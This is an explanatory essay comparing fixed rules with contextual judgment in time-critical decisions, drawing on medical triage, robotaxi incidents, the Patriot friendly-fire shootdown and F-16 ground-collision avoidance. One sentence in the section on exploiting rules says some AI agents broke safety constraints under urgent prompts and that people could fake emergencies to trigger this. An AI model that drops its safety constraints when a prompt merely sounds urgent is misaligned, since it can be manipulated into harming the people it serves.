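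The study also left out the patients whose cases were most like a two-second emergency. It excluded injured people, patients who arrived in cardiac arrest, and anyone who died or entered intensive care within the first hour. It also excluded the roughly 30% of patients who left the department or moved to less intensive care within 24 hours.

Bonadia and colleagues cite other studies with mixed results. In Denmark, a quick look at the patient predicted death better than a systematic triage procedure did. In ambulances, one of the warning scores was more sensitive than clinicians' judgment but less specific. In another study, half of the patients who needed time-critical treatment scored below the usual alarm threshold of NEWS2, a widely used warning score. Many of them had conditions that don't immediately affect vital signs.

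### Why formulas won the older contests

Psychologists had been comparing judgment with formulas for decades before these studies, and the formulas usually did at least as well. Paul Meehl started the debate with a 1954 book. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviewed 136 studies and found that formulas were almost always at least as good as judgment. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of human health and behavior. It found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

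Meehl's book discusses an objection that the psychologist Gordon Allport made in 1942. Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, this doesn't give any particular delinquent an 80% chance of doing so, because that person's own history will lead to one outcome or the other. He thought someone who knew all the causes could predict the case perfectly.

That may be true, but nobody knows all the causes. Someone who knows only the 80% figure will be right 80% of the time by predicting a new offense in every case. A judge who tries to pick out the exceptions but can't recognize them will do worse. If this judge predicts a new offense for a random 80% of the group, 68% of the predictions will be right, made up of 64% who are correctly predicted to reoffend and 4% who are correctly predicted not to. Treating each case as unique improves predictions only if the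 judge can tell which cases are different.

The older results seem to contradict the English and Italian ones. Fuller and colleagues even write that studies have consistently found clinical judgment to be superior. One review they cite, by Schriger, Elder and Cooper (2017), found that researchers seldom compare decision aids with physicians' judgment, and that when they do, the aids are seldom better. Both sets of results could be right, because the studies compared different things.

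Grove and Meehl define the comparison as one between two ways of combining a given set of data. People are fairly good at collecting information and less good at combining it, so a formula has its greatest advantage in combining. A paramedic also collects information that the checklist lacks, such as how the patient looks and how badly the car is damaged. When the paramedic does better than the checklist, this extra information may be the reason.

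The rules also differed. Many of the older formulas were statistical models fitted to past outcomes, while triage checklists often come from expert opinion. An ambulance checklist typically counts a patient as positive if any item applies, and a model that weighed the same items could well do better. When judgment beats a checklist, a designer should therefore test a fitted model too before concluding that the machine needs judgment.

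Experience may also matter. Bonadia and colleagues suggest that emergency triage is a good setting for learning, because nurses see many similar patients and soon find out what happened to them. This matches Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition, which are that the situation contains reliable cues and that people have had the chance to learn them. A psychologist predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend may not find out for years, if ever.

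### The broken leg

In the best-known argument for letting judgment overrule a formula, the formula predicts from someone's habits that they will go to the movies tonight, but an observer knows that the person has just broken a leg. The observer should ignore the formula, because broken legs are too rare to have affected the data and the formula has no cue for them.

Hardly anyone disputes this example, but people see exceptions like the broken leg where there are none. CogSci Summaries, a collection of notes on research papers, quotes Dawes and colleagues' conclusion that clinicians left to themselves "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'". Dawes and colleagues accept that a clinician who spots a rare fact may beat the formula in that case, but they report that overall accuracy is higher when the clinician relies only on the formula.

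A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 800 right. Ten of its 200 errors involve a decisive fact that the formula doesn't use. A judge who reverses only those ten answers raises the total to 810. Now suppose the judge also treats 90 ordinary cases as exceptions, where the formula is right about 81% of the time. Reversing those answers corrects 17 errors and creates 73 new ones, and the total drops to 754.

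The judge breaks even at about 16 false exceptions for every 10 real ones, when half of all overrides are correct. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, overrides help only when more than half of them are correct. The judge's accuracy in cases where the judge and the formula agree doesn't matter.

The English crews seem to have passed this test, at least in the West Midlands. Only about 11% of the patients whom the checklist would flag there had a serious injury, so a crew that ignored flags at random would have been right to ignore them about nine times in ten. But that crew would also have missed serious injuries in proportion to the flags it ignored, whereas the actual crews found as many as the checklist did. Unless the difference in samples explains this, the crews must have told many of the false alarms from the real ones, or found serious injuries that the checklist missed.

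Whether overrides help depends partly on how good the rule is. People can fairly easily improve on a crude rule that raises many false alarms, but a well-fitted formula leaves them less to correct. A review cited by Fuller and colleagues found that crews' compliance with their triage rules ranged from 21% to 91% in different places. A designer can learn more by recording each override and checking whether it was right than by measuring compliance.

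Designers can also add a known exception to the rule. If the machine has a sensor that detects broken legs, the rule can include a line about them. The argument for judgment is strongest for facts that nobody thought to list but that the machine can still recognize as decisive.

### AI triage

Most tests of AI triage compare software with existing procedures, and few separate judgment from rules. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, Boğa (2026) divided 18,000 adults at a hospital in Istanbul equally among three triage systems, all used by nurses. Two were established rule-based systems, the Emergency Severity Index and the Manchester Triage System. The third was Infermedica, a commercial AI product. A nurse enters the patient's age, sex and one to three main symptoms, and the software asks further questions, calculates a risk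 score and recommends a triage category.

The reported results strongly favor the AI system. Complications affected 4.42% of its patients, compared with 10.25% of the Manchester group, and their odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower.

These figures are hard to believe. The narrow confidence interval that Boğa reports for the difference in deaths would require roughly 150 deaths in the AI group and 370 in the Manchester group, or about 2.5% and 6% of the patients. Yet the study excluded anyone with unstable vital signs or an immediate need for life-saving treatment. In Rome, only about 0.4% of patients died within 24 hours. Triage mainly changes the order in which doctors see people, so it is also unclear how a different triage system could prevent so many deaths among fairly stable patients.

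Boğa warns that the study took place in one hospital over about three weeks and can't firmly establish cause and effect. Even reliable results would be little help in choosing between rules and judgment, because none of the groups relied on the nurses' own judgment and the study left out the patients for whom seconds matter most.

Bonadia and colleagues cite two other tests of automated prediction. In one, an AI warning system was about as good as physicians at predicting which hospital patients would get worse, and combining the two may have been better than either alone. But a better prediction, like extra computation, is useful only if it leads to a better action. In the second test, a randomized emergency department trial published in 2025, the software predicted outcomes more accurately than clinicians did, but the trial found no improvement in what happened to patients.

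DARPA, the US military's research agency, has sponsored two programs on triage. In its Triage Challenge, teams use drones, ground robots and other sensors to look for signs of serious injury. The teams compete largely on collecting cues, which could then feed either a simple rule or a more elaborate model. The In the Moment program deals with decisions on which experienced people disagree, such as whom to treat first on a battlefield. Its researchers study how closely an algorithm's choices match those of human decision-makers the algorithm's users trust.

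Judging an algorithm by how closely it matches a trusted medic is different from judging it by how many lives it saves. Matching the medic makes sense as a standard where people disagree about values, such as whether to use scarce supplies on one badly injured soldier or on three with lesser wounds. On a factual question, such as whether a casualty is bleeding internally, an algorithm that perfectly copied a medic would also copy the medic's mistakes.

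### From human recognition to machine reasoning

Not all of the human results apply to machines. In Hart and colleagues' exercise, judgment was faster than the rule because experienced responders recognized what they saw. Language models that reason before answering made better decisions in the timed tests, but often too late. The 72-second first impressions are therefore not evidence for a system that works through its options in writing.

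The closer equivalent of a responder's first impression is a trained network that goes directly from sensor data to an action or a risk estimate. Waymo's rapid driving component works this way. Such a network can be quick, but like the human experts, it needs informative cues and many cases with known outcomes. Its training data can supply both if the labels record what actually happened. A network trained on paramedics' decisions instead will learn to imitate paramedics.

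Some human experts haven't had enough practice either. Klein, Burkle and colleagues (2016), in *Qualitative Analysis of Surveyed Emergency Responders*, surveyed 403 emergency workers, 60% of whom had never triaged patients in a disaster. Only 8% relied mainly on gut feeling, but the group ranked it fourth among six influences on their decisions, ahead of the patient's age and the available supplies. Klein and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether ambulance workers' judgment improves triage, and suggest that inexperience may explain the studies in which it didn't. Disaster responders have to apply what they learned from ordinary accidents, just as a machine trained on ordinary traffic has to apply that training in a rare emergency.

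Grove and Meehl's review of research on formulas and clinicians supports mechanical methods over human judgment. In their terms, a trained network is also a mechanical method, because it combines its inputs by a set computation. The review therefore gives no reason to prefer a rule with three cues to a larger model fitted to the same outcomes.

A general-purpose language model is harder to classify as a rule or as judgment. It runs on a computer, but its developers usually haven't fitted it to triage outcomes, and it can change its answer when a prompt sounds more urgent or repeats a question. The older studies would lead us to expect these faults in a clinician. A language model may also recognize a "broken leg" exception that no designer listed, which a small fitted model can't do.

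Designers could test these possibilities directly by running the crude rule, a fitted model, a fast network and a slower reasoning model on the same recorded emergencies. Each method should receive the same sensor data, and its computing time should count toward the deadline. If a method answers too late, it should be scored on the machine's default action, even if its answer was correct.

Only the cases where two methods disagree show which is more accurate. Suppose a fast network and a crude rule choose differently in 2% of emergencies. A test with 850 recordings would produce about 17 disagreements, the same number as in Hart and colleagues' exercise, and could detect only a large difference in accuracy. With 10,000 recordings there would be about 200 disagreements, and a split of 115 to 85 would be unlikely to arise by chance. The designer could then examine each of the 200 cases to find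 out whether the network had detected something decisive or just another false exception.

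## How fixed rules fail outside their intended conditions

Millions of cars already use a fixed rule for automatic emergency braking. A radar or camera measures the gap to the vehicle ahead and how quickly the gap is shrinking. Dividing the gap by the closing speed gives the time to collision, so a gap of 20 meters that shrinks by 15 meters per second leaves 1.3 seconds. If this time falls below a stored limit and the driver hasn't reacted, the car brakes on its own.

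PARTS (2025), a partnership between carmakers and the US government, found that automatic emergency braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49%. The reduction was 46% for 2015–2017 models and 52% for 2021–2023 models. According to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025), the study matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports on 21.2 million crashes.

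Automatic emergency braking that detects pedestrians reduced single-vehicle frontal crashes with people outside cars by only 9%. One likely reason is that a pedestrian can appear from the side with a second's warning, whereas a vehicle ahead is large and usually stays in the lane for a while.

Speed also affects whether automatic braking can prevent a crash. In Philadelphia, a Ford traveling at 72 mph hit stopped vehicles. The NTSB concluded that the car's collision avoidance systems would have been more likely to help at the posted limit of 45 mph. Suppose a car detects a stopped vehicle 40 meters ahead and immediately brakes hard. From 45 mph, it stops in about 25 meters. From 72 mph, it needs about 65 meters, so it hits the vehicle at about 45 mph.

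The crash figures probably leave out some of the harm from needless braking. If the study followed the usual practice of counting only crashes in which the equipped car hit the vehicle in front, it missed those in which the car braked for no reason and was hit from behind. Most needless stops don't cause a crash, so they don't appear in police reports either. In 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation after hundreds of Honda owners complained of unexpected braking, but complaints can't show how often it happens. Smart Cities Dive reports that Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, filed a recall over sudden braking after an investigation that included data on 7,632 hard-braking events.

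Emergency braking is still a good rule, because a vehicle a second away is closely tied to a collision and braking is rarely the wrong response to it. Other rules have failed badly when conditions changed.

### The same-inputs test

When a rule fails, judgment might not have done better. A reviewer can check by asking what a competent judge would have done with the same information and time. If the judge would have taken the same action, the fault lies in the information. For example, if a car's camera doesn't register a pedestrian, the car won't brake for her, however long it takes to choose an action.

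If the judge would have done better than the rule, the designer should then ask whether a different rule would have done just as well, because the failure of one rule is not necessarily a reason to avoid rules altogether.

The test also requires deciding what counts as the input. The input to a rule is often a label, such as "side impact", that other software has produced from raw sensor data. A system that uses contextual judgment will repeat the label's errors if it receives only the label, but it may detect them if it can examine the sensor data.

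### A fallback that caused the worst injury

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a Nissan driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. Cruise (2024) published an analysis of the crash by the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines Exponent's timelines with those in a law firm's report. The times below are relative to the robotaxi's impact with the pedestrian.

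| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger another stop |
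| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Cruise's cars followed a fixed rule after a collision, based on what the car had hit and which part of the car was hit. The software treated anything that wasn't a motor vehicle as a vulnerable person. After a frontal collision with such an object, the car would make an emergency stop. A side collision was classed as less severe, and the car would pull into the outermost lane.

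The software wrongly recorded a side collision. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, bent toward the next lane. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error made the software treat that position as unacceptable.

The car had more information than the label "side impact." It had been tracking a pedestrian until a fraction of a second before the impact, it was treating what it hit as a person, and a side camera showed her legs throughout. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would not have continued without investigating. A system using judgment might also have pulled over if it had received only the label, but the rule fails the same-inputs test if the inputs include the sensor data.

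The car also had time to wait. Once it had stopped, waiting would have done little harm beyond blocking a lane, yet it waited only a twentieth of a second. Suppose dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute. By the formula for choosing between errors, the car should stay put if the chance that someone is underneath is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. After a car hits a pedestrian and loses track of her, the chance is far higher than that.

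A simpler rule would have been enough: after hitting anything other than a vehicle, stay still until a person has checked the scene. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, so they could have seen the scene before the car moved if it had waited at most about three more seconds. Koopman recommends a brief wait of this kind and says a car should know the position of everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it, before it moves.

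Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because a car might pull over "instead of remaining stationary", according to the company's description of the defect, which NHTSA quotes. Engineers call the stopped state that such a maneuver aims for a *minimal risk condition*, but Koopman points out that the standard definition requires only a stable stop, not the lowest possible risk.

A designer can look for this problem by checking whether a fallback action can move the machine and, if so, which sensor readings the action depends on. Here the rule relied on the location of the impact, which the sensors were least able to measure at that moment. Tests of a fallback should therefore start from the situations that follow a failure. For a car, that would mean placing a dummy in front, at each side and underneath, and checking that the car does not move.

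### Hundreds of cars waiting for the same help

Two years later, on December 20, 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses and turned off traffic lights across the city. Fortune (2025) reports that Waymo cars stopped at dark signals, some of them in the middle of the intersection, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in place for a reply.

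The Voice of San Francisco reports from a city hearing that Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages among just over 800 cars, and that the company had about 70 remote assistants. One city employee spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for emergency services. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation.

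A calculation with partly invented numbers shows how suddenly such a system can fail. Suppose 800 cars are driving, all 70 assistants are on duty and each confirmation takes one minute. If each car needs help about once an hour, about 13 assistants are busy at any time and hardly any car waits.

Now suppose that a power cut makes each car request help after every five minutes of driving. The assistants can handle 70 requests a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets an answer about every 11.4 minutes. It spends five of those minutes driving, one getting its answer and more than five waiting. At any moment, about 380 cars are waiting. If the cars requested help after every 15 minutes of driving instead, 50 assistants would be busy on average and the queue would nearly disappear.

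Asking for help is a sensible fallback when help comes quickly, so a test of one car would not have revealed the problem. Waymo says that it set up the confirmations early in its deployment and that they worked in smaller outages. But the rule was intended for a smaller fleet than Waymo had by the time of this outage.

The cars' sensors were apparently working well enough. Someone sitting in one of the cars, with the same view and several minutes to think, would probably have crossed when the way was clear. A timer could also have helped, such as one that made the car look for a safe place out of the intersection if no answer came within 30 seconds. Waymo chose to give the fleet more information. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that the company can now send instructions to all its cars in a regional outage, so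 they don't need to send a request about each dark light.

Replacing the rule with a reasoning model would not necessarily prevent such jams. If every car ran the same model and it was too cautious about dark intersections, the cars would still stop together. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent.

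Similarly, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026 (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). One passenger said that a stop on an elevated ring road turned a 20-minute trip into one of nearly two hours (Wang, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, 2026). The transport researcher Zhu Xichan thought that the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's servers, but the company had not explained the cause. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that China then suspended new robotaxi licenses.

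Zhu said that the Wuhan cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside, the maneuver that did so much harm in the Cruise accident. Koopman suspects that public anger about earlier robotaxis blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move so quickly. A designer who fixes one of these failures can easily cause the other. The rule needs a cue to tell the two situations apart, such as whether the car has just hit something.

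Other shared causes stopped Waymo's cars in 2026. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that cars ran out of charge and blocked San Francisco traffic over the holiday. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars got stuck at flooded streets during a November storm and the company paused its service in the city. An operator can watch for this kind of failure by counting how many machines are using the same fallback at once. Before deployment, it can simulate the whole fleet meeting the same trigger, with a realistic number of staff.

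### A definition of "missile" that included an aircraft

On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.

The system recognized anti-radiation missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic request for identification. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq might have used. The Tornado's flight path met these criteria as it descended toward its base. The aircraft also failed to reply, probably because its identification equipment was faulty.

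A rule can fail because its criteria are too broad. Suppose a rule treats anything that doesn't reply to an identification request as a missile. To use invented numbers, say 10,000 friendly aircraft fly past for every missile attack, missiles never reply, and 2% of friendly aircraft fail to reply. The rule would then misidentify 200 friendly aircraft for every missile it correctly identified.

Suppose a missile battery tracks 200 friendly aircraft for each enemy missile. If it uses a broad definition of a missile's flight path that fits every missile and one in ten of the aircraft, it will classify 20 friendly aircraft as missiles for each real one. If a narrower definition fits the missiles the enemy actually has and only one in 1,000 of the aircraft, the battery will identify five real missiles for each friendly aircraft it misclassifies. Covering missiles that the enemy doesn't have adds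 false alarms without catching any more attacks.

The battery's crew made the final decision to fire, so the accident is also evidence about judgment. They had about a minute to decide. They had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had covered generic threats rather than false alarms. The battery's communications equipment had not fully arrived, so they had a poor picture of the traffic around them.

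With those inputs, human judgment didn't correct the classification. More time might have helped, since the board thought the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a missile aimed at the battery. The strongest remedy was to narrow the definition before the war, when nobody had to decide within a minute.

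Designers can test whether a rule's category is too broad by running the rule on large amounts of harmless traffic from the place where it will operate. For the Patriot, that would have meant recorded flights of friendly aircraft landing at nearby bases, including some with failed identification equipment. If a high share of the matches are harmless, the category is too broad, even if the rule catches every missile in the test.

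### Patients who don't fit the cut-offs

START's cut-offs suit most adults but can misclassify young children. A healthy toddler can breathe more than 30 times a minute, which START treats as a sign of immediate danger. A baby can't walk or obey a command, so START would put every baby in the immediate group or among the dead. JumpSTART, the version for children, therefore uses a wider range of breathing rates and a different test of mental status.

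Adapting the rule doesn't make it accurate, though. Suda and colleagues summarize a 2021 study of 31,093 injured patients aged 15 or under, which applied JumpSTART to those under 9 and START to the rest. Of the 1,572 patients who should have been marked immediate, 54% were, and specificity was 85%. This means about 850 of these children were correctly marked, about 720 were missed, and about 4,400 others were wrongly marked as immediate.

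For older adults, the more common worry is that a dangerous injury will look minor. An 80-year-old who falls may walk and talk normally at first despite bleeding inside the skull. A 2015 study, also in Suda and colleagues' review, used the records of 530,695 trauma patients to test moving those above a certain age from START's minor group to its delayed group, with no other changes to the rules.

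| Version of START | Patients apparently moved up | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 84.6% |
| Adjusted for patients over 60 | 91,163 | 85.5% |
| Adjusted for patients over 75 | 53,195 | 85.8% |

The last column is the pairwise measure used for the Placentia and Rome patients, with death as the worse outcome. The adjustment for patients over 75 moved fewer people and ranked patients slightly better than the adjustment for patients over 60. But it improved the ranking in only about one pair in 100, and it seems to have moved 10% of all patients into a more urgent group. In a disaster, that could lengthen the wait for people already in that group.

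None of these patients came from mass-casualty incidents. The size of the age effect also depends on the rule and the outcome. In Malik and colleagues' registry data, the BCD Triage Sieve ranked 73% of such pairs correctly for adults under 65, but only 62% for older adults.

A paramedic who sees that the casualty is a baby would not wait for it to obey a command, so judgment clearly passes the same-inputs test there. With older patients, judgment may be no better than the rule. The English ambulance crews missed far more of the serious injuries in very old patients than in children. Both a rule and an experienced person can miss an injury that produces few visible signs.

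An overall accuracy figure can hide failures like these, because a small group has little effect on the average. A designer should report both kinds of error separately for each group the machine will meet, and check that each group has enough serious cases. For a car, the groups might include children, wheelchair users and people walking bicycles.

### People who learn what the machine will do

A rule can also stop working because people change their behavior in response to it. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), by the urban planner Adam Millard-Ball, describes one way this could happen with driverless cars. Pedestrians and drivers play a version of the game of chicken, in which each wants the other to give way but both want to avoid a collision.

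Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 point by stepping out immediately instead of waiting for a gap, and loses 1,000 points in a collision. If the car fails to stop with probability q, stepping out is worth

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 1,000

and waiting is worth 0.

| Chance that the car fails to stop | Value of stepping out |
|---|---|
| 1% | −9.0 |
| 0.1% | about 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 |

A small chance that a human driver is distracted is enough to keep this pedestrian on the sidewalk. If the pedestrian is sure that the car will stop, stepping out is always better than waiting. Once someone is in the road, the car's best action is to stop, because stopping causes a short delay and not stopping could kill them. The pedestrian can predict this, so the car has no believable way to discourage people from stepping out.

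Judgment doesn't solve this problem. A car that assessed each situation but always braked for pedestrians would be just as predictable as one with a fixed rule. To make waiting the better choice, the car would have to hit more than about one in 1,000 people who stepped out, which no designer could accept. Something other than the car's braking decision, such as a fine, has to deter pedestrians. A 5% chance of a 50-point fine would reduce a pedestrian's score by 2.5 points on average, more than the 1 point gained by stepping out.

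A car that always tries to stop will not always succeed. At 25 mph it needs about 8 meters to stop even if it brakes hard immediately, so it cannot stop in time for a pedestrian who steps out 5 meters ahead, expecting it to. Confidence in robotaxis could therefore cause collisions as well as delays. It is less clear how many people behave this way, since the game assumes that they know the risk and care only about time and safety.

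There is better evidence that people will deliberately exploit a rule. In 2023 activists in San Francisco found that they could immobilize a robotaxi by placing a traffic cone on its hood. A person with the same camera view would immediately recognize the prank, so judgment could have done better than the cars' software. But the car might still need someone to remove the cone, and driving off with activists nearby could be dangerous.

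Reasoning systems also have weaknesses that people can learn to exploit. For example, anyone who noticed that some agents broke their safety constraints under urgent prompts could invent an emergency. A fixed rule that ignores such prompts would be harder to manipulate in that way.

When people exploit a rule, it usually triggers more often, especially at particular places or times, without a matching change in traffic or weather. Designers can't detect this beforehand from ordinary test data, because the people in the data didn't know the rule. Designers can instead explain the rule to testers and pay them to stop the car, delay it or lure it into a bad position.

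### Whether reasoning copes better with the unfamiliar

One argument for keeping fixed rules despite these failures is that a machine that can think about situations its designers didn't foresee also depends on past cases. Its training may not cover the new situation, and a designer can't easily list the conditions under which its judgment is reliable. Some gaps in a short rule are easier to see, such as the lack of a question about age in START.

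The Cruise accident gives some support to this argument, because part of the car's contextual judgment failed before its collision rule did. The car used a deep learning model to predict where other road users would go. The pedestrian first took 2.6 seconds to cross the robotaxi's lane, while the car sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the model predicted that she would be out of the way in time.

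About two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but the software checked only whether either path conflicted with the robotaxi's own. Cruise employees later called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that a car must be able to respond reasonably to nearly all such events, even those caused by others. He also notes that California law requires drivers to take care and slow down or otherwise protect a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A crude rule to slow down for anyone in the crosswalk would have given the car more time.

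Exponent and Koopman disagree about how much that failure mattered. Exponent says the first impact may have been unavoidable and that a typical human driver could not have reacted in time. Koopman stresses another of Exponent's findings, that the car would have avoided her completely if it had requested braking as soon as she landed in its lane.

Newer systems still have trouble with unusual situations. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep encountering situations they have "no script to handle" as the company expands. Waymo's cars have a component for interpreting unusual scenes, but these reports don't show whether it misjudged the situations or didn't affect the cars' response. They also leave out the unfamiliar scenes the cars handled well, so they can't show how often reasoning helps.

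On the other hand, Exponent expected an attentive driver who had run over a pedestrian to stop and investigate, though few drivers have ever been in that situation. General knowledge about people and cars would be enough to choose that action. A machine with similar knowledge might do the same. The timed tests of language models don't show whether it would, because they varied task difficulty and the time available, but not how familiar the situations were.

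Testing the rule and the reasoning system on the same recorded emergencies could settle which works better, provided the emergencies were rare and new to both. A model trained on reports of the Cruise accident might stay still after hitting a pedestrian, but that wouldn't show that it could handle an accident nobody had anticipated.

Another crude rule finally stopped the Cruise car. The pedestrian's body was resisting the car's motion, and one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The software treated the mismatch as a fault and stopped the car, which might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The rule worked without detecting the person under the car because it used wheel motion and didn't depend on the tracking that had already failed.

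## Dividing decisions between rules and judgment

A designer doesn't have to give every decision to a rule or every decision to judgment. There are at least four ways to combine them:

| Arrangement | How it works | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment, with a simple rule as a last resort | Judgment runs the machine until a monitor finds that the fallback action is about to become impossible | Machines with a fallback that nearly always works if it starts in time |
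| A rule with listed exceptions | The rule applies unless one of a few named conditions holds | Exceptions that designers know about and sensors can recognize |
| Both in parallel | A rule and judgment work on the same case, and one of them has precedence | Tasks that need an answer at once but leave some time to improve it |
| Deliberation beforehand | Designers compute the best action for each situation, and the machine looks it up | Situations that a few numbers can describe |

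### A simple rule as the last resort

The *Simplex architecture* switches from a complex controller to a simple, verified one when the complex controller is about to put the machine in danger. The computer scientist Lui Sha described it in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity." Crenshaw (2008) explains that the design aims to combine the safety of the simple controller with the features of the complex one.

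The complex controller normally runs the machine. Just before the machine carries out each command, a monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe afterward. The monitor doesn't have to decide whether the command is a good one, which may be impossible in the time available.

Suppose a delivery vehicle is moving at 15 meters per second toward a parked truck. Its simple controller can brake at 6 meters per second squared, which stops the vehicle in 18.75 meters. The monitor runs ten times a second. With 21 meters left, the complex controller commands the vehicle to continue at the same speed, perhaps because it plans to steer around the truck. The monitor allows this because it would leave 19.5 meters, which is still enough to stop. Repeating the command would leave only 18 meters, so the monitor blocks it, and the simple controller stops the vehicle 0.75 meters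 from the truck.

Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the simple backup controller, so the complex controller can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify. In *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, Mehmood, Bak and colleagues (2021) also drop the requirement to prove beforehand that the backup controller is safe, and add more checks while the system is running.

The backup is also designed for particular conditions. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a machine behaves, so that the original design no longer works. If worn brakes slow the delivery vehicle at only 4 meters per second squared, it needs 28 meters to stop. A monitor still set for good brakes will switch to the backup 19.5 meters from the truck, and the vehicle will hit the truck at about 8 meters per second.

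The F-16 fighter jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has a similar structure, with the pilot supplying the judgment. The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS Introduction* describes the system's two main parts as a monitor that predicts collisions with the ground and a controller that flies the plane away from them. Pilots can black out in hard turns or lose track of which way is up. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged plane into the ground accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

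Auto GCAS compares the plane's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the plane is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list its design principles in order of priority:

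1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

Saving the pilot is Auto GCAS's whole purpose, but it comes last because a pilot rarely needs saving, whereas a badly designed system could cause trouble on any flight. Pilots can also turn the system off, and then it can't save anyone.

The second principle requires a late trigger. To find out how late, test pilots flew toward terrain and pulled up when they reached their limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than intended. Lyons and colleagues use the term *nuisance budget* for the time between this limit and the last moment when a maximum-effort recovery would clear the ground. Aviation Today (2018) reports that, in testing, the last point at which an alert pilot could prevent a crash was 1.5 seconds.

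The late trigger also allows the rule to be so simple. Ten seconds before a possible impact, a pilot flying low through a valley probably has a plan, and a machine would need judgment to recognize it. By the last second or two, an alert pilot would already have acted, so nearly all the remaining cases are emergencies, and pulling up is almost always the right response to them.

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes one such case. A student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn of more than 8 g, and the jet fell from over 3 miles to under 4,400 feet. The instructor, watching from another plane, kept calling for the student to recover. With less than four seconds left, the jet rolled upright and climbed.

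In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither count has a date, so the lower one may be older. Both pilot counts exceed the 10 lives the Air Force had expected to save over the F-16's remaining years of service. The system is still in use, and the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that engineers are expanding and upgrading it.

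A count of saves leaves out any harm a system causes. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, recommend the *risk ratio*, which is the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. Suppose 100 planes would crash without a system. If 12 still crash with it and the system causes one more crash, the risk ratio is 0.13. A ratio above 1 means the system causes more crashes than it prevents.

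Designers also had to decide what happens if the pilot moves the controls during a recovery. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research center, engineers found that a pilot override of only 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. They therefore locked the pilot out of roll and yaw. The pilot can still pull up harder, and can always cancel the recovery with a switch on the control stick or a push of 19 pounds. This lets the pilot override the rule deliberately but makes it unlikely that a startled movement will do so.

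### A rule with listed exceptions

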